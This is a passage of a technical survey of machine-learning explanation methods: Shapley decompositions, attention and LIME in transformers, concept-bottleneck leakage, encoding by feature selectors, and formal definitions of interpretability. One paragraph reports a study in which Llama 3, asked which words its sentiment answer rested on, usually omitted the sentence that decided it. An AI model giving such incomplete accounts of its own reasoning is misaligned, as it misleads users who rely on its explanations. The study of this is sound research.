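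At n = d, the n-Shapley values equal the dividends, so they form a complete functional decomposition of f. At lower orders, they distribute the larger interactions among the smaller sets, sometimes with odd results. Enouen and Liu tabulate the share each smaller set receives. If a function's only nonzero dividend is 1 and belongs to a set of 20 features, order 2 gives each pair 1/19 and each feature −9/20. Every feature then seems to lower the output considerably, although none does. Faith-Shap gives each feature a smaller negative value, −3/35.

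The correspondence also works in the other direction. Any way of writing f as a sum of terms defines a value function, where v(S) is the sum of the terms whose features all lie in S. Choosing a value function is therefore equivalent to choosing a decomposition. For example, F also equals −x1 + 2·x1·(x2 + 1), one of the ambiguous forms from the discussion of additive models. At (1, 1) this gives v({1}) = −1, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 3, so the Shapley values are (1, 2) instead of (2, 1).

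### The recovery theorem

Suppose f is an additive model of order n, meaning that none of its terms involves more than n features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that under marginal removal, the n-Shapley values are the terms of such a model, evaluated at x. Under conditional removal, the same holds if the features are independent. In these cases, the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap values of order n equal the n-Shapley values.

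The argument for marginal removal has two steps. First, each term of f adds an amount to v(S) that depends only on which of the term's own features are in S. The term therefore has a zero dividend for any set that includes another feature, and f has a zero dividend for any set of more than n features. Second, each of the three indices equals a set's own dividend plus multiples of the dividends of sets with more than n features. Those are zero, so each index equals the set's own dividend. Neither step requires independent features.

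Take the additive function G(x1, x2) = x1² + 2·x2, with both features uniform on [0, 1]. Its marginal Shapley values are

φ1 = x1² − 1/3 and φ2 = 2·x2 − 1.

These are the two curves of G, each shifted to average zero. At (1, 1) their values are 2/3 and 1, and adding the average output of 4/3 gives the prediction of 3. The result would be the same if x2 were an exact copy of x1.

The running example is not additive, so order 1 has to fold the interaction into the single features. With independent uniform features, the Shapley value of feature 1 is

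φ1 = (2·x1 − 1) + (x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2).

At x1 = 1, the Shapley value of feature 1 ranges from 0.75 to 1.25, depending on x2. A plot of this value against x1 for many inputs therefore shows points scattered around a curve instead of lying on it. An order-2 explanation moves the product into the pair term and leaves 2·x1 − 1 for feature 1, so the scatter disappears.

The theorem recovers one representation of f, which need not be the one that training produced, because pair terms make the curves ambiguous.

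Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the theorem with the default version of KernelSHAP. They trained an additive model without interactions on census data about travel, and for the feature they plotted, the KernelSHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve. Higher-order effects are harder to estimate. Their method evaluates v for all 2^d subsets, and each value is an average over sampled data. In a test with ten features, they could measure a three-feature checkerboard pattern precisely but could only detect a seven-feature one. Small samples also produced lower-order effects that the function does not have.

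### Conditional removal is stricter

Enouen and Liu prove a counterpart for conditional removal. They track how the Shapley values change as one feature varies at a time, which gives a curve for each feature. These curves distinguish the models in a class exactly when the models' conditional decompositions have no interaction terms. A similar theorem holds for Faith-Shap.

Having no interaction terms is the same as being additive of order 1 when the features are independent, but it is a stricter condition when they are dependent. The linear function x1 + x2 is additive, but as shown earlier, it has a conditional interaction of −1 at (1, 1) when the features are normal with correlation 0.5. For the same features, even f = x1 has an interaction term, −0.5·x2.

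A short calculation shows how strict the condition is. Let f = a(x1) + b(x2), with both curves centred. The conditional interaction is then

−E[b(X2) | X1 = x1] − E[a(X1) | X2 = x2].

This is zero everywhere only if knowing one feature does not change the expected height of the other feature's curve. If the two features are normal and correlated, only constant curves meet this condition.

This result is consistent with the recovery theorem. Both require the dividends above some order to be zero, but the dividends come from different value functions. An additive model has no such dividends under marginal removal, even when its features are dependent, whereas under conditional removal the dependence creates them. Only the earlier work's result on conditional removal is limited to independent features, although Enouen and Liu describe the whole work that way.

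One direction of their theorem is also too strong as stated. For the linear functions β1·x1 + β2·x2, where x1 and x2 have correlation 0.5, the conditional Shapley curves have slopes β1 + β2/4 and β2 + β1/4. Anyone who knows that f is linear can solve these two equations for the coefficients, so the curves distinguish every model in the class, despite the interaction terms. The direct reading, in which the user takes the Shapley curves to be the model's own curves, still fails.

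Enouen and Liu call an interaction a synergy if its covariance with the output is positive, as in the running example with independent features, and a redundancy if the covariance is negative, as in x1 + x2 with correlated features. A user cannot tell from the Shapley values which kind is present.

### Training an additive model as a check

As a practical test based on this theory, Enouen and Liu propose training an additive model on the same data as the black box. If the additive model matches the black box's accuracy or can imitate its predictions, they consider Shapley values generally trustworthy for that dataset. Otherwise, either the additive model needs better training or more interaction terms, or the Shapley values obscure interactions that matter.

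InstaSHAP, a masked training method, trains an additive model to imitate the black box's output. It draws masks according to the Shapley weights and counts a term only when all its features are present. The user can then compute Shapley values in a single pass through the additive model. On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated the true Shapley values better than FastSHAP, which trains an unrestricted network to predict them.

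The table shows the results of the check on three datasets. The row for bicycle rentals gives the error as a share of the variance, so lower is better. The other rows give accuracy.

| Task | Black box | Additive, order 1 | Additive with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover, seven types | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Birds, 200 species | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
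| Birds, 37 families | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

In the bicycle data, the missing interaction is mainly the familiar one between hour and working day. On the first two datasets, an additive model with a few interactions does slightly better than the black box, so there is little reason to use the black box and explain it afterwards.

The eight-point drop on the tree data must come from effects that are not additive. Enouen and Liu point to a redundancy between altitude and soil type, since some soils occur only at certain altitudes. But redundancy alone cannot explain the drop, because an additive model can represent x1 + x2 perfectly however correlated the features are.

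For the bird images, the black box is ResNet-50, and each feature is a patch of the image. The order-1 model adds up contributions from single patches, and the model in the last column allows interactions within blocks of 3 × 3 patches. The model with 2 × 2 blocks reached 45.8% on species and 66.3% on families, so the larger blocks barely helped. Enouen and Liu conclude that the network relies on interactions over longer distances or among more patches, though they acknowledge that a better additive architecture might close part of the gap.

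Failing the check is a useful warning, but a black box can pass by matching an additive model's accuracy without being additive itself. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the interactions in several classifiers and found that k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training examples, tended to be less accurate than an additive model while relying on very high-order interactions. Such a classifier would pass a test of accuracy, but its Shapley values would mix many interactions. Comparing predictions instead of accuracy avoids this problem. Even then, only marginal Shapley values are guaranteed to match the additive model's curves. Under conditional removal, x1 + x2 passes the check but still has an interaction term.

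### Is attention an explanation?

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention mechanism computes a weight for each token that determines how much the token counts in the next step. These weights are never negative, they sum to one, and the model uses them to make its prediction, so many researchers have presented them as explanations.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against this practice. They required that attention correlate with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that different attention weights lead to different predictions. Neither requirement held in their experiments on several language tasks.

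Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed a trained model's attention weights without retraining the rest of the model, so training might never produce the new weights. They trained complete models with alternative attention and argued that attention can be one of several explanations. Later researchers found that whether attention serves as an explanation depends on the task. For example, attention in language models follows grammatical relations fairly well, which can be useful to know even if it does not explain a particular prediction.

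Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, note that both sides of the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions relied mainly on experiments. They study a transformer small enough that the explanations can be written as formulas.

### A transformer with one layer

The model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For a single attention head, it works as follows:

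1. Each token t becomes a vector e_t, which encodes the word and its position.
2. Two learned matrices turn e_t into a key k_t = W_k·e_t and a value v_t = W_v·e_t. A special classification token supplies a third vector, the query q.
3. Token t gets the score s_t = q·k_t/√m, where m is the length of the key vectors. Its attention α_t is exp(s_t) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all tokens.
4. A final weight vector w turns each value into a number u_t = w·v_t, and the output is f = α1·u1 + α2·u2 + ... .

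We can think of u_t as the score of token t, so the output is a weighted average of scores. The model classifies a review as positive when the output is positive. The full model averages the outputs of several heads, each with its own matrices.

This has the same form as a self-explaining network, with the votes as concepts and the attention weights as their coefficients. The intrinsic explanation is the list of contributions α_t·u_t, which sum to the output. The attention weights alone are an incomplete explanation because they leave out the votes u_t.

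Suppose that four tokens have attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and votes of 0, −2, 2 and 2. The output is 0 − 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0. The first token has the most attention but contributes nothing, and dropping it and rescaling the other weights to sum to one leaves the output at 0. The second token has the next highest attention but contributes negatively, so dropping it and rescaling raises the output to about 0.86. Attention weights cannot show this difference because they are never negative.

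The example also shows why Jain and Wallace's second requirement can fail. The third and fourth tokens have the same vote, so moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output. Putting all the attention on the first token also gives an output of 0. Sarpong and Commey summarise the general point that a model's output does not determine its attention weights.

### What the gradient adds

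Lopardo and colleagues derive the gradient of the output with respect to the vector e_t:

∇f = α_t·W_vᵀw + (α_t/√m)·(u_t − f)·W_kᵀq.

The first term is the effect of a change in e_t through the token's vote, with its attention held fixed. The second is the effect through the token's attention. More attention moves the output towards the token's vote, so this term is zero when the vote already equals the output. Both terms contain the factor α_t, which explains why some gradient measures correlate with attention in this model. But the gradient's direction and size also depend on w and the value matrix, which are not used to compute the attention weights.

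Multiplying the gradient by the input e_t gives one number per token:

gradient times input = α_t·u_t + α_t·(u_t − f)·s_t.

The first part of gradient times input is exactly the intrinsic contribution, so the two explanations coincide if one holds the attention weights fixed or if the token's vote equals the output. Otherwise, gradient times input also includes the token's effect on the attention weights.

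### What LIME adds

For text, LIME replaces random words with a special "unknown" token. Let α′_t and u′_t be the attention and vote at position t if unknown tokens replace the text. Lopardo and colleagues' theorem gives the coefficient of the word at position t as approximately

(3/2)·(α_t·u_t − α′_t·u′_t).

LIME thus compares a word's contribution with that of its replacement. If the two are equal, the word's coefficient is near zero, however much attention the word receives. The choice of replacement token therefore affects the explanation.

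The theorem assumes that all tokens in the document are distinct, that the votes and scores stay within fixed bounds, and that LIME uses many samples and a large bandwidth. The document has T tokens and the model's window has T_max positions. Both grow large, with T = T_max^ε for some ε between 0 and 1. The proof has error terms of order T_max^(−3/2) and T_max^(ε−2), but the published statement gives the error as T_max raised to the larger of 2 − ε and 3/2. This must be a misprint, since such an error would grow with the window, and the exponents should be negative.

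Even with the signs corrected, the formula is still wrong, as two simple cases show. If attention is uniform, the output is exactly linear in which words are present, so least squares recovers the true coefficients, (u_t − u′_t)/T_max, without the factor 3/2. If all votes equal the same nonzero number, the output never changes and every LIME coefficient is zero, but the formula gives a nonzero result whenever α_t and α′_t differ. In both cases the error is of order 1/T_max, as large as the coefficients.

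These discrepancies come from two steps in the proof. It treats every number of removed words as equally likely even when a given word stays, although a word is more likely to stay when few words are removed. It also neglects small errors for individual tokens that add up over the whole window. For documents much shorter than the window, approximating the output as linear in the removed words gives

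α_t·(u_t − f) − α′_t·(u′_t − f).

This version passes both tests. It also resembles the second term of the gradient, since a word matters to the extent that its vote differs from the output. A word with a vote of zero can still have an effect, because it takes attention away from the other words. Lopardo and colleagues' main conclusion still holds after these corrections, since LIME depends on the votes and can be negative where attention is high.

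In their experiments, the original formula agreed well with LIME on a review of 99 tokens. That review filled 39% of the 256-position window, far from the limit in which the theorem applies. Over the whole test set, the average distance between predicted and actual coefficient vectors was 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing the typical length of these vectors.

The methods can also disagree on an ordinary sentence. For "attention based explanations are popular but questionable", the average and maximum attention over the heads both ranked "popular" highest, while the other methods did not. All the methods gave "questionable" a large weight, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that its contribution was negative.

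### Deeper transformers

The formulas apply to a single layer with no further non-linear steps and no skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads each, which reached 82.22% accuracy. On one negative review, the correlation between its LIME coefficients and the average attention in the first layer was −0.424. With absolute values, the correlation was 0.672. This fits the idea that attention reflects the size of an effect but not its direction, although one review is very little evidence. In slides for a talk on the same work, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025) still list more layers, skip connections and non-linear steps as future work.

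*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) points out that using attention to explain a deep model also assumes that each position in every layer still corresponds to its original token. But after the first layer, each position already combines information from several tokens.

One common response is attention rollout, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a product over the layers. Each layer contributes the matrix (A + I)/2, where A contains its attention weights and the identity matrix I represents the skip connection. The product tracks how attention accumulates through the network, but it leaves out what each token contributes to the output. Its entries are never negative, so it cannot show that the second token in the example above lowers the output. Transformer relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, instead passes the class score backwards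 through the attention and the other layers, keeping the total the same at each layer.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, after setting negative gradients to zero. In the one-layer model, the gradient with respect to α_t is the vote u_t if we treat the attention weights as free variables. Grad-SAM would therefore return the intrinsic contribution α_t·u_t for tokens with positive votes and zero for the rest. Keeping the negative gradients would give the full intrinsic explanation.

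## Explaining through concepts or selected inputs

Attention weights are by-products of an architecture designed for accuracy. Two other kinds of self-explaining model compute the prediction only from something chosen to be readable, either a list of named concepts or a small part of the input. But these concepts or inputs can carry more information than the user reads in them, and then the explanation misleads the user even though the model does base its prediction on it.

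### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has the form

f(x) = g(c(x)).

The network c scores each named concept, such as "has a red breast" for a photograph of a bird, and a simple function g predicts the label from the scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Training requires examples annotated with both the concepts and the label. If g is linear, the explanation is the list of weighted scores. Users can correct a score they think is wrong and see how the prediction changes.

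On the four corners of the running example, F equals the concept "x1 is 1" plus twice the concept "both features are 1". At (1, 1), these concepts contribute 1 and 2. The second concept represents the interaction, so its contribution doesn't have to be divided between the features.

### Leakage

Now suppose that the only concept is "x1 is 1", that the four corners are equally likely, and that training produces these scores:

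| Input | True concept | Score | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.9 | 3 |

Rounding the score always gives the right concept, but g can also recover F exactly, because the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 reveals x2. A user who takes 0.9 for the model's confidence in the concept will miss this. Such a concept score leaks, meaning that it carries information about the label that the concept does not contain.

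Information theory makes this measurable. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and the mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. With c for the true concepts and ĉ for the scores, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

In the example, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about F half the time, so H(y | c) = 0.5 bits. The score removes all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

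Many recent papers use a different measure, concept-task leakage, which *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes for concept i as

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

Its value here is (1.5 − 1)/1.5 = 1/3. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, compares how much information two scores give about each other with how much the true concepts give about each other.

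CTL can miss leakage. If the score labelled "x1 is 1" actually contained x2, it would carry only 0.5 bits about F, less than the true concept does, so CTL would be zero, while the conditional measure would still be 0.5 bits. CTL also measures one concept at a time, so it misses information about the label that appears only when g combines several scores.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four architectures, with one training run each:

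| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the prediction passes through the bottleneck. Another new benchmark, *CBM-Bench* (2026), adds a measure of purity, which tests whether each concept corresponds to one score or is spread across several.

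A more direct test is to shuffle the concepts. If a model relies on their meaning, its accuracy should then fall to chance, which is 10% on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used tests of this kind and found strong leakage in a label-free bottleneck, whose last layer predicts the class from continuous concept scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

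Leakage also makes corrections less useful, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out. In the example above, a user who changes 0.8 to 1 to confirm the concept gives g a value that did not occur in training. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to g removes the leakage in the table, but leaves g without the information to choose between 1 and 3 whenever x1 = 1. Rounding does not remove leakage if the concept predictor's mistakes are informative, as they would be if it returned x2. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting the predictor to the bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy when the concepts omit information needed for the task.

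### Selecting first, predicting second

In a select-then-predict model, a selector chooses a few features of each input, and a predictor receives their values with all other features masked. The selected features are the explanation. Unlike a sufficient reason, they need not determine the prediction on their own. L2X and a similar method, INVASE, train the selector and predictor together.

Because the selector has access to the whole input, its choice of what to show can reveal the label. Suppose it shows patch A of an image for class 0 and patch B for class 1. The predictor can then infer the label from the visible patch's position, even if both patches are blank. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) let L2X show a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and it still classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness reveals very little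 about a digit, so most of the information must have come from the choice of pixel.

They also prove that training rewards this. If the input determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and training penalises larger selections, then the optimal selector shows at most one feature per input. Similarly, on the four corners of the running example, the selector can show nothing when F = 0, x1 when F = 1 and x2 when F = 3. At (1, 1) the explanation is then "x2 = 1" and the prediction is 3, which is correct, even though F averages only 1.5 over the corners where x2 = 1.

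### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this problem into a statistical condition. Let v be a subset of the features and a its values, and let E_v be 1 when the selector chooses v and 0 otherwise. An explanation method encodes if, for some set of explanations (v, a) that occurs with positive probability,

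y and E_v are dependent given x_v = a.

Equivalently, the label has a different distribution when the selector shows v with values a than when x_v simply equals a. In the running example, F is certainly 3 when the selector shows "x2 = 1", but it is equally likely to be 0 or 3 when we know only that x2 = 1. Leakage is similar because the label again depends on something beyond what the user reads, which is the exact score in leakage and the act of selection here.

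Encoding is harder to notice when the selected features are relevant. Puli and colleagues give an example with three random bits a, b and c. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A selector shows a in the first case and b in the second. When the selector shows a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9, but knowing only that a = 1 gives a probability of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The difference comes from c, which the selector used but did not show.

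Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured, and so whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the reason the scan mattered. They call troponin a control flow feature and prove that joint training favors selectors that omit such features.

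### Tests that detect encoding

Puli and colleagues grade evaluation methods by how well they detect encoding explanations. A weak detector never gives an encoding explanation the best possible score, while a strong detector ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

- ROAR and FRESH, as the paper formulates them, remove the selected features and check how well the rest predicts the label. In the example with three bits, b and c reveal nothing about the label once a is gone and c = 1. The encoding selector therefore gets the best score, and neither test is even a weak detector.
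- EVAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, trains a separate predictor on random subsets, so the choice of subset carries no information about the label. The score is the average log-probability this predictor gives to the true label. EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.
- STRIPE-X starts from EVAL-X and subtracts α times the average mutual information between y and E_v given the shown values. This penalty is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode, so a large enough α makes the test a strong detector.

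For the three bits, the scores in natural logarithms work out as follows:

| The selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and whichever of a and b matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of a and b matters | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the selector may show only one feature, the encoding explanation has the highest EVAL-X score. Limits like this are common because people want short explanations. An α of about 2.5 would be enough to make the encoding explanation rank last in this example, but an explanation that encodes only slightly needs a larger α. Both parts of STRIPE-X also rely on trained models, whose errors affect the score.

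REAL-X, also by Jethani and colleagues, was designed to prevent encoding but has the same problem. It trains its selector against a predictor fitted to random subsets. Puli and colleagues tested it on composite images in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image.

They also tested explanations by the language model Llama 3. Each short text described a day with one adjective and a film with another, and a final sentence either confirmed these descriptions or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and all the words it based its answer on. For more than 70% of the texts, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence that determined which one applied. The STRIPE-X score was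 −2.78, below −0.69, the lowest score a non-encoding explanation could have on these texts.

### Combinatorial shortcuts in attention

Attention can transmit a label in the same way, because later layers receive the values multiplied by the attention weights. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a combinatorial shortcut. For instance, a classifier could attend to the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever the words mean.

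To show that this happens, they trained film-review classifiers that computed attention from the whole review but could place it only on the first five words and on four meaningless tokens, A to D, added to every review. With simple pooling after the attention layer, token A received 68.0% of the attention on positive reviews and 0.1% on negative ones, where tokens B, C and D together received over 93%. With a more complex network after the attention layer, the four tokens together received 17.0% of the attention on positive reviews and 85.2% on negative ones. These figures are from the training set, which is appropriate for testing how the model fits its data.

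Bai and colleagues trace the problem to the later layers, which receive only the combinations of inputs and weights that the attention layer produces. They propose either training those layers first with random attention and then freezing them, or reweighting the training examples so that the attention weights no longer predict the label. Both remedies improved the explanations from L2X. But random attention resembles the random subsets of REAL-X, and the test with coloured images suggests that random attention would not stop a selector from leaving out control flow features.

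### Inference equivariance

Leakage and encoding are failures of interpretability, so a precise account of them should come with a definition of success. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose one that involves a model m, a user whose reasoning is a function h, and a translation τ from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if

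τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Translating and then reasoning must give the same result as computing and then translating. They call this property inference equivariance.

Their example is an unknown function of two variables that describe a picture of a 0 or a 1:

| Picture | X1 | X2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

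Let τ translate X1 as "is a one", X2 as "is red" and Y as "is even". For the second picture, the function computes Y = 1, which τ translates as "even". The user can instead translate the inputs as "not a one, not red", infer that the digit is a zero, and conclude that it is even. If the two results agree on every input, the user can predict the function's output without running it.

Checking every input is rarely possible. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2^100, or about 10^30, versions. (The paper compares this with the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is far larger, but 10^30 is already hopeless.) Its main theorem therefore gives conditions under which the check takes fewer than exp(D) steps for D input features. This is possible if and only if there are K < D concepts C such that:

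- C keeps all the information about Y, so no input feature Xj adds anything once C is known: I(Y; Xj | C) = 0.
- τ is a sound translation of every concept and of Y, meaning that it preserves which objects each term applies to.

The proof that these conditions suffice is short. The user needs to check only the combinations of concepts. If each of the K concepts is either present or absent, there are at most 2^K combinations, or 1,024 for ten concepts.

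The converse is weaker than it looks because its proof counts the rows of a table, which assumes that the user checks every row. A user who knows that a model is linear can determine it completely from D + 1 well-chosen inputs, without using concepts. The theorem also shows only that g, one half of a concept bottleneck, becomes easier to check. It assumes that the scores from c measure the concepts they are named after, and verifying that for every possible image is as hard as the original problem.

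Barbiero and colleagues define task leakage as a failure of the first condition, I(Y; X | C) > 0. They accept well-controlled task leakage when the concepts are incomplete, but they consider leakage between concepts always undesirable.

### Does some translation make every function interpretable?

Barbiero and colleagues point out that, under their definition, any function is interpretable in principle. One can choose h = m and leave the variables untranslated, or let τ compute m(x) and have the user read off the result. This is the same loophole as setting e = f with g the identity, which made every model satisfy the bare equation for intrinsic explanations.

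Requiring translations to be sound restricts the second route. In the paper, a concept is a set of statements paired with a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those that satisfy every statement and the statements are exactly those true of every object. A sound translation may replace "red" with the Latin "rubrum", because both apply to the same objects, but not with "unum", which means "one". It therefore cannot attach an arbitrary term to an input to get the right answer. But if the vocabulary has a word for every possible set of objects, "the inputs on which F is 3" is also a concept, so soundness rules out little unless the user's vocabulary is fixed in advance.

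Even with a fixed vocabulary, a model's variables can fail to match their intended meanings. If the variables for "zero" and "one" are swapped, a second error in the reasoning can restore the correct answer about parity. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The designer cannot detect it from outputs alone, so they have to align the variables with their meanings by other means, such as concept labels.

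The first route, h = m, is ruled out only if the user is also fixed. In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) describe the user by a class of mental models, such as all linear ones, and require h to belong to it. A user who can reason only linearly about x1 and x2 cannot predict the running example, since no linear function has the values 0, 1, 0 and 3 on the four corners. If the user also has the concept "both features are 1", F becomes linear in the concepts and the same user can predict it. Fixing the user answers most of the objection, but it makes interpretability depend on the user as well as the model.

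### Symmetries or composition

The 2026 paper treats inference equivariance as one of four symmetries, which are transformations that preserve some structure. Information invariance requires a smaller set of variables that keeps everything relevant to the task. Concept-closure invariance requires sound translations. Structural invariance requires the model to come from a class the user can reason about. The paper argues that predicting a model's output is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the model, and hypothesizes, without proof, that all four symmetries together are sufficient.

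It also dismisses traditional feature attribution, because attributions stay in the original input space and do not guarantee a smaller set of variables. This objection is fair for images, but less so for a loan application with ten fields, which is already small.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) start from the parts of the model instead of its outputs. They separate the model's wiring diagram from the function each box computes. An interpretation must explain each box both by its place in the diagram and by what it computes, and the two explanations must agree. A label such as "edge detector" is therefore acceptable only if the box detects edges.

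This definition could also admit trivial explanations, since "a mathematical function" correctly describes every box. Gauderis and colleagues rule these out by requiring that a reader can reconstruct each box's function from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε. Copying out the weights would meet this requirement, so they also prefer the shortest faithful explanation. Because an explanation's length depends on the reader's language and prior knowledge, the paper replaces it with a measure computed from the model.

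The two definitions give different results for models that reach the same outputs by different steps, such as the sum and product versions of the running example. If the user sees only x1, x2 and the result, inference equivariance either holds for both versions or fails for both. A compositional interpretation must follow the steps, so it explains the two versions differently. Inference equivariance suits a user who wants to predict a model's decisions, while compositional interpretation suits an engineer who wants to repair one of the model's parts.

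### Steerling-8B, an inherently interpretable language model

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues applied the bottleneck idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Besides nativeness, their definition of inherent interpretability has four conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention on the output to within a tolerance ξ.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the inputs or internal states that the intervention creates.
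- Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
- Coverage: the attributed variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

They want three kinds of attribution from the model, each with its own requirement:

| Attribution | What it returns | Main requirement | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Effect of removing each input token | Training includes missing tokens | The model learns to fill in masked tokens |
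| Concept | Contribution of each concept, plus a residual | Concepts lie on the path to the output | An additive concept layer before the output |
| Training data | The most similar training passages | Similarity in the model's own representation | A searchable index of about 11 billion passages |

To label text with concepts, Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a system that annotated 1.5 trillion tokens with them. People who saw only the words typical of a concept rated how well various names fitted it, from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar concepts. The ratings covered only a sample of the library.

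The concept layer splits the last hidden state h into three vectors,

h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of labelled concept vectors, u is a weighted sum of unlabelled ones, and ε is the remainder. The score of each output token is linear in h, so it splits exactly into the same three parts. But ε is by definition whatever remains, so the split would be exact for any concepts at all. This is the freedom that self-explaining networks have in their coefficients. It also limits agreement, which is exact only if ε stays fixed when someone edits a concept. Recomputing ε would cancel the edit.

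The explanation therefore depends mainly on coverage, the share of the output that the concepts account for. Training randomly drops ε and fits the unlabelled concepts to what the labelled ones leave over. In Steerling-8B, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output, but this figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which have no human description. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. A separate penalty discourages linear dependence between k and u, but non-linear dependence can remain. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures leakage directly.

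Training on masked text teaches the model to represent a missing token meaningfully, so the mask is a valid baseline for input attribution. However, the attributions are computed with Integrated Gradients, whose path passes through mixtures of the mask and the real token that do not occur in training. The attributions also do not necessarily match the effect of removing one token, just as those in the running example differ from the effects of removing single features.

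Steerling's training-data attribution is not claimed to show which passages caused an output. It also does not meet the paper's own requirement, because the index contains vectors from a different model. A small network translates Steerling's internal state into that model's space before the search.

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The other models also differ in their data and training, so this comparison does not isolate how much interpretability lowers performance.

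Smaller experiments give a more direct comparison of models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computation. The fitted loss fell slightly faster with computation when the layer was present. Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the smallest models, in which the concept layer holds about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. They conclude that the performance lost to the layer does not grow with scale. All four interpretability metrics improved with more computation, although Steerling-8B's concept contribution was 0.876, below the 0.915 predicted from the smaller models.

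## Sufficient reasons and the cost of computing explanations

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. If a model would reject every loan application with a particular applicant's income and past arrears, those two features are a sufficient reason for rejecting that applicant. Attributions lack this logical guarantee, and the features that a selector shows to a predictor may not provide it either. However, short sufficient reasons can take a great deal of computation to find.

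### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let f be a classifier, x an input, S a set of features and R the remaining features. S is a sufficient reason if

f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for every input z.

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, so the interesting sufficient reasons are minimal, meaning that removing any feature makes them insufficient. Many authors call these abductive explanations.

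A contrastive reason is a set of features that could change the prediction. S is contrastive if

f(z_S, x_R) ≠ f(x) for at least one input z.

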